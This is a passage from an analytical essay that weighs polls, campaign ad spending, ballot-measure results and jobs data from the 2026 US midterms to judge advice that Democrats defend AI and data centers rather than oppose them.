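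Johnson would probably accept part of the progressives' charge, since his organization blamed billionaires for the attacks on Bores. But he would disagree with Sanders where the charge leaves no room for honest differences of opinion. A Democrat may, for example, support a data center because the county needs the jobs.

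## Do voters, jobs data and the 2026 elections support his advice?

A Democrat who backs a local data center for its jobs will usually disagree with most of the people who live near it. But a voter can feel uneasy about AI, want rules for it and object to a nearby data center, and still vote based on the price of groceries. For a candidate deciding whether to follow Johnson's advice, the salience of an issue, meaning how much it affects people's votes, matters as much as their opinions about it.

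### What voters think

Americans were uneasy about AI and supported regulating it before the 2026 campaign. The Quinnipiac poll that the Revolving Door Project's writers used in 2025 found that poorer households expected AI to do more harm than good. In a Gallup survey that spring, 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Neither finding weakens Johnson's argument much, since he can accept a narrow rule.

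Opposition to nearby data centers is a bigger problem for Johnson. Ari Weitzman, managing editor of the newsletter Tangle, cites a March 2026 Gallup poll in which 71 percent of adults opposed new AI data centers in their area. In August, a University of Massachusetts survey of 1,000 adults found that 65 percent opposed construction in their communities, as did 52 percent of Republicans, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Lundry (2026) reports in *Data Center Doldrums* that NBC and CBS exit polls on Election Day both found 76 percent opposed.

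These polls asked different people different questions, so they can't show whether opposition rose between March and November. The big change was from the year before. Data centers were "a practical non-issue" as recently as 2025, according to *It was a data center election after all* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*.

In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40 to 40 percent on data centers nationally, but 52 percent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 percent opposed them in their own town. This pattern, which Johnson knows from housing, supports his view that much of the hostility isn't toward the technology itself. But that doesn't help candidates much, because every data center has to be built in some town, where residents may oppose it.

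Johnson's interest in false alarms fits less well with the reasons people give. In an October 29 poll that OpenAI paid for, TrueDot.ai asked 1,952 registered voters what worried them about data centers. Higher electricity bills were named by 23 percent, harms from AI by 15 percent, strain on the grid by 15 percent, and water by 13 percent. A candidate who corrected every myth about water would address the main worry of about one voter in eight. When the Massachusetts researchers let people answer in their own words, a larger share, 28 percent, mentioned the environment.

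In a University of Houston poll, 76 percent of Texas voters expected a new local data center to raise their electricity bills. Fact-checking can't settle whether it would, because that depends on who pays for the grid. Building more power supply would at least address the worry.

### How much they cared

Polls on how much AI matters to voters have produced figures from 3 percent to 57 percent. The figures below come from Lundry, except for NBC's October poll, which Reason reports.

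| Poll (2026) | What it asked about data centers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News, October | Are they the most important issue facing the country? | 3% |
| TrueDot, October 29 | Are they the most important issue in your vote? | 3% |
| AP Voter Poll, election | Were they crucial to your vote? | about 25% |
| TrueDot, half the sample | Did candidates' positions influence your vote at all? If so, how much? | 33% |
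| NBC News exit poll | Were AI and data centers a crucial or major factor? | 56% |
| TrueDot, other half | How much did candidates' positions influence your vote? | 57% ("a lot" or "some") |

The two TrueDot rows are the most useful because the firm split its sample at random, so the wording almost certainly produced the 24-point gap. When asked how much something mattered, people tend to give it some credit, but many say it didn't matter if the pollster offers that answer first. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a low number, but a comparison between random halves would be hard to bias, and NBC got the same 3 percent on a similar question.

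The 56 percent in NBC's exit poll is also lower than the figures for other issues. Ninety percent of voters called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89 percent the cost of living, and 74 percent the war in Iran. Lundry concludes that this was "an affordability election" and that data centers were the part of it people could see and vote against.

That helps Johnson less than it seems to, because a voter who tells a pollster that the cost of living comes first may be thinking of a power bill, and may blame the data center for it. A candidate who answers complaints with corrections can also easily seem not to be listening. Among TrueDot's respondents, 28 percent said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, more than the 23 percent who cited the data centers themselves.

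### Was the backlash overstated?

At the end of 2025, some Democrats wanted their party to be "proudly, loudly, without reservations, anti-AI," as Politico put it. They reasoned much as the Revolving Door Project did, but also hoped that opposing AI outright would unite blue-collar and white-collar workers in a way that mild regulation would not. Eric Levitz disagreed in Vox's *The political backlash to AI is overstated* (2025).

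If the backlash means opposition to data centers, events in 2026 contradicted his thesis. Politicians in both parties changed their positions to accommodate the backlash, and voters nearly always voted to block data centers when they had the chance.

The thesis did better as a claim about AI itself. Few voters named even data centers as their top issue, and those who worried about data centers mentioned their bills more often than harms from AI. The results are therefore consistent with a narrow campaign about who pays for electricity, which Johnson could support. They don't show that Democrats needed to be unreservedly anti-AI.

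### How the parties moved

Electricity was already an issue in November 2025. Democrats won the governorships of Virginia and New Jersey that month after campaigns that emphasized electricity prices, and they won two seats on the commission that regulates Georgia's utilities.

Republicans then began to retreat. Governor Greg Abbott had called Texas the "epicenter of AI development" that same November. Egger reports in *Politicians Suddenly Notice Everybody Hates Data Centers* that by August 2026 Abbott had paused new data centers during an audit of their energy use and was boasting that he had halted up to 1,800 projects. Trump did not retreat. He wrote that communities should refuse data centers only "if they want to end up being backwards and poor," which made it harder for other Republicans to change the subject.

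The National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republicans to the Senate, warned in an August memo that Sherrod Brown, the Democrat running in Ohio, had built his campaign against Senator Jon Husted around opposition to data centers. "Brown is using it because it works," the committee wrote, calling data centers "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck." This is better evidence than a Democrat's boast, because Republicans had no reason to flatter Brown. But Weitzman says the committee sent a memo about data centers to AI companies that month, and if it wanted their help, it had a reason to alarm them.

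Advertising about data centers was almost entirely on one side. When Otterbein and Thompson (2026) asked AdImpact, the firm that tracked the ads, for any that made an overtly positive case for data centers, it could not identify one. Campaigns and outside groups spent $173 million on data center ads in the general election, of which Democrats spent $140 million and Republicans $28 million, according to their article, *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war*.

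This was a small share of all campaign advertising. Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) reports that total spending for the cycle had passed $7 billion by late October. The two totals cover different periods, but they suggest that data center ads accounted for roughly 2.5 percent of spending. The share was higher on broadcast television in July, when AdImpact found that 8 percent of campaign spending went to ads about data centers or AI.

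*The AI Election* (2026), by Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns for tighter rules on technology companies, counted 136 federal and governors' races with Democratic ads on tech accountability. The group had found only two ads mentioning Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. It argues that campaigns test messages before paying to air them, so this many campaigns can't all have been wrong. The ads are reasonable evidence of what consultants believed. However, campaigns also copy one another, and operatives from both parties told the New York Post just before the election that attacks on data centers were performing poorly.

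The lack of positive ads about AI is weak evidence against Johnson's advice, because it suggests that no campaign thought such a message would work. But it also means that nobody tried the message at any scale, so the election can't show how a candidate who defended AI's benefits would have done.

### The November results

Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Aronoff (2026) reports in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* that they had secured 54 Senate seats and 259 House seats by November 6, with some states still counting. Critics of data centers won some of the most surprising races. Mansoor (2026) reports in *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* that the new Democratic governors of Georgia, Ohio and Texas had all promised moratoriums. Abdul El-Sayed won his Senate race in Michigan. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews beat a Republican senator whom her ads called "Data Center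 Darline."

The local votes were even more lopsided. Ballotpedia, a website that tracks elections, counted 41 measures, and the side favoring limits won 40. Lundry counted 46 wins for restriction out of 47 measures, typically with about 77 percent of the vote. The issue was already contested in these places, often because residents had gathered signatures, and only about 260,000 people voted across all the measures. Still, the results suggest that it is hard to persuade a town after a company has announced a project. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80 percent of voters chose to overturn the rezoning even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier.

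The wording of the measures supports Johnson's advice slightly more. In advisory votes on whether people wanted data centers at all, 81 percent favored restriction. Measures that only set up a procedure, such as requiring a public vote on big developments, averaged 51 percent. In Perry, Ohio, 87 percent of voters approved a measure that sets conditions rather than a ban, requiring any very large data center that seeks a tax break to post a bond first. That is close to what the invented candidate in Johnson's style would offer, though it was one vote in one small place.

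### Did data centers decide any races?

Ohio is the best case for saying they did. Sherrod Brown won a state that Trump had carried by 11.2 points in 2024. He led by 1.9 points when CNN projected the result with 88 percent of the vote counted, according to Stevenson (2026), in *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats' Senate chances*, and by about five points in Lundry's account four days later. Democrats spent nearly $28 million on data center ads there, and Republicans spent nothing. In October, a Bowling Green State University poll found that 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data center construction, reports Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*.

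But Democrats also won Senate seats in Texas, Iowa and South Carolina, which Trump had carried by wider margins than Ohio. Texas ranked fifth in data center advertising, with just over $11 million, so spending in each of the three states was less than half of what Democrats spent in Ohio. Iowa and South Carolina are smaller and cheaper to advertise in, but Texas isn't. Something with a larger effect than these ads was moving votes across the country. David Niven, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, told Newsweek before the election that the biggest factor in Ohio was the collapse in Trump's popularity.

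Every count of winners and losers has the same problem. Most candidates who attacked data centers were Democrats, and Democrats won almost everywhere, so these candidates would have done well as a group even if AI had not influenced a single vote. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it was published had records favorable to AI. To judge whether those records hurt them, we need to know how many of the Republicans who kept their seats had similar ones. If 80 percent of all House Republicans did, for example, then about 12 of any 15 picked at random would have had records favorable to AI.

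A better test would compare Democrats with other Democrats. Reason cites an analysis, posted on X, in which Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't. This is weak evidence for Johnson's advice, because campaigns buy the most ads where races are close, and a Democrat heading for a 30-point win would have had little reason to run one. Reason offers another explanation, that Republicans had also turned against data centers, which left Democrats less to attack.

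Exit polls can't settle the question either. Most voters who opposed data centers backed Democrats, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), but most Republicans also opposed one in their area and still voted Republican. A Hart Research exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). Climate Power, which publicized the poll, takes a side in the debate, and an advantage on an issue doesn't show that the issue changed anyone's vote. But if the number is roughly right, it weakens Johnson's case, because Democrats could lose some of that advantage by softening their position.

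Wisconsin came closest to testing a friendlier position. In the Democratic primary for governor, David Crowley, who wanted to allow data centers if they used green energy and union labor, beat Francesca Hong, who ran hard against them. Garofalo (2026) reports in *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results* that Crowley's Republican opponent then attacked him as "Data Center David Crowley," but Democrats won the governorship and both chambers of the legislature. So a Democrat could take a conditional position and still win, at least in a very good year for the party. Neither Crowley's win nor Brown's proves whether that position helps or hurts a candidate.

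### Layoffs and construction jobs

The jobs data support Johnson against anyone who says that AI has already caused mass unemployment. Companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs count that Fortune reported in December. That is about 5,000 a month. The country has roughly 160 million payroll jobs, and employers lay off or fire more than a million people in an ordinary month. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to HRD America, a trade publication.

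Layoff counts don't show that workers are safe from AI. The counts can be too high if companies blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. But companies can also stop hiring, which hurts people looking for a first job and never appears as a layoff. Hiring had stalled by November, and payrolls fell by 6,000. Goldman sees AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. Past layoffs are also weak evidence of what better AI will do.

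Goldman also estimates that construction employment tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above its earlier trend. Subtracting the layoffs from this figure would not give the net effect on jobs, because the layoffs are a running total over three and a half years and the construction figure is the number of extra jobs at one time. Many of the people laid off have found other work, and the construction jobs last only while companies keep building.

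The construction boom gives a Democrat who thinks like Johnson a real benefit to defend, and it makes a national moratorium more expensive than its supporters usually admit. But a graphic designer who has just lost a job can't easily become an electrician on a building site in another state.
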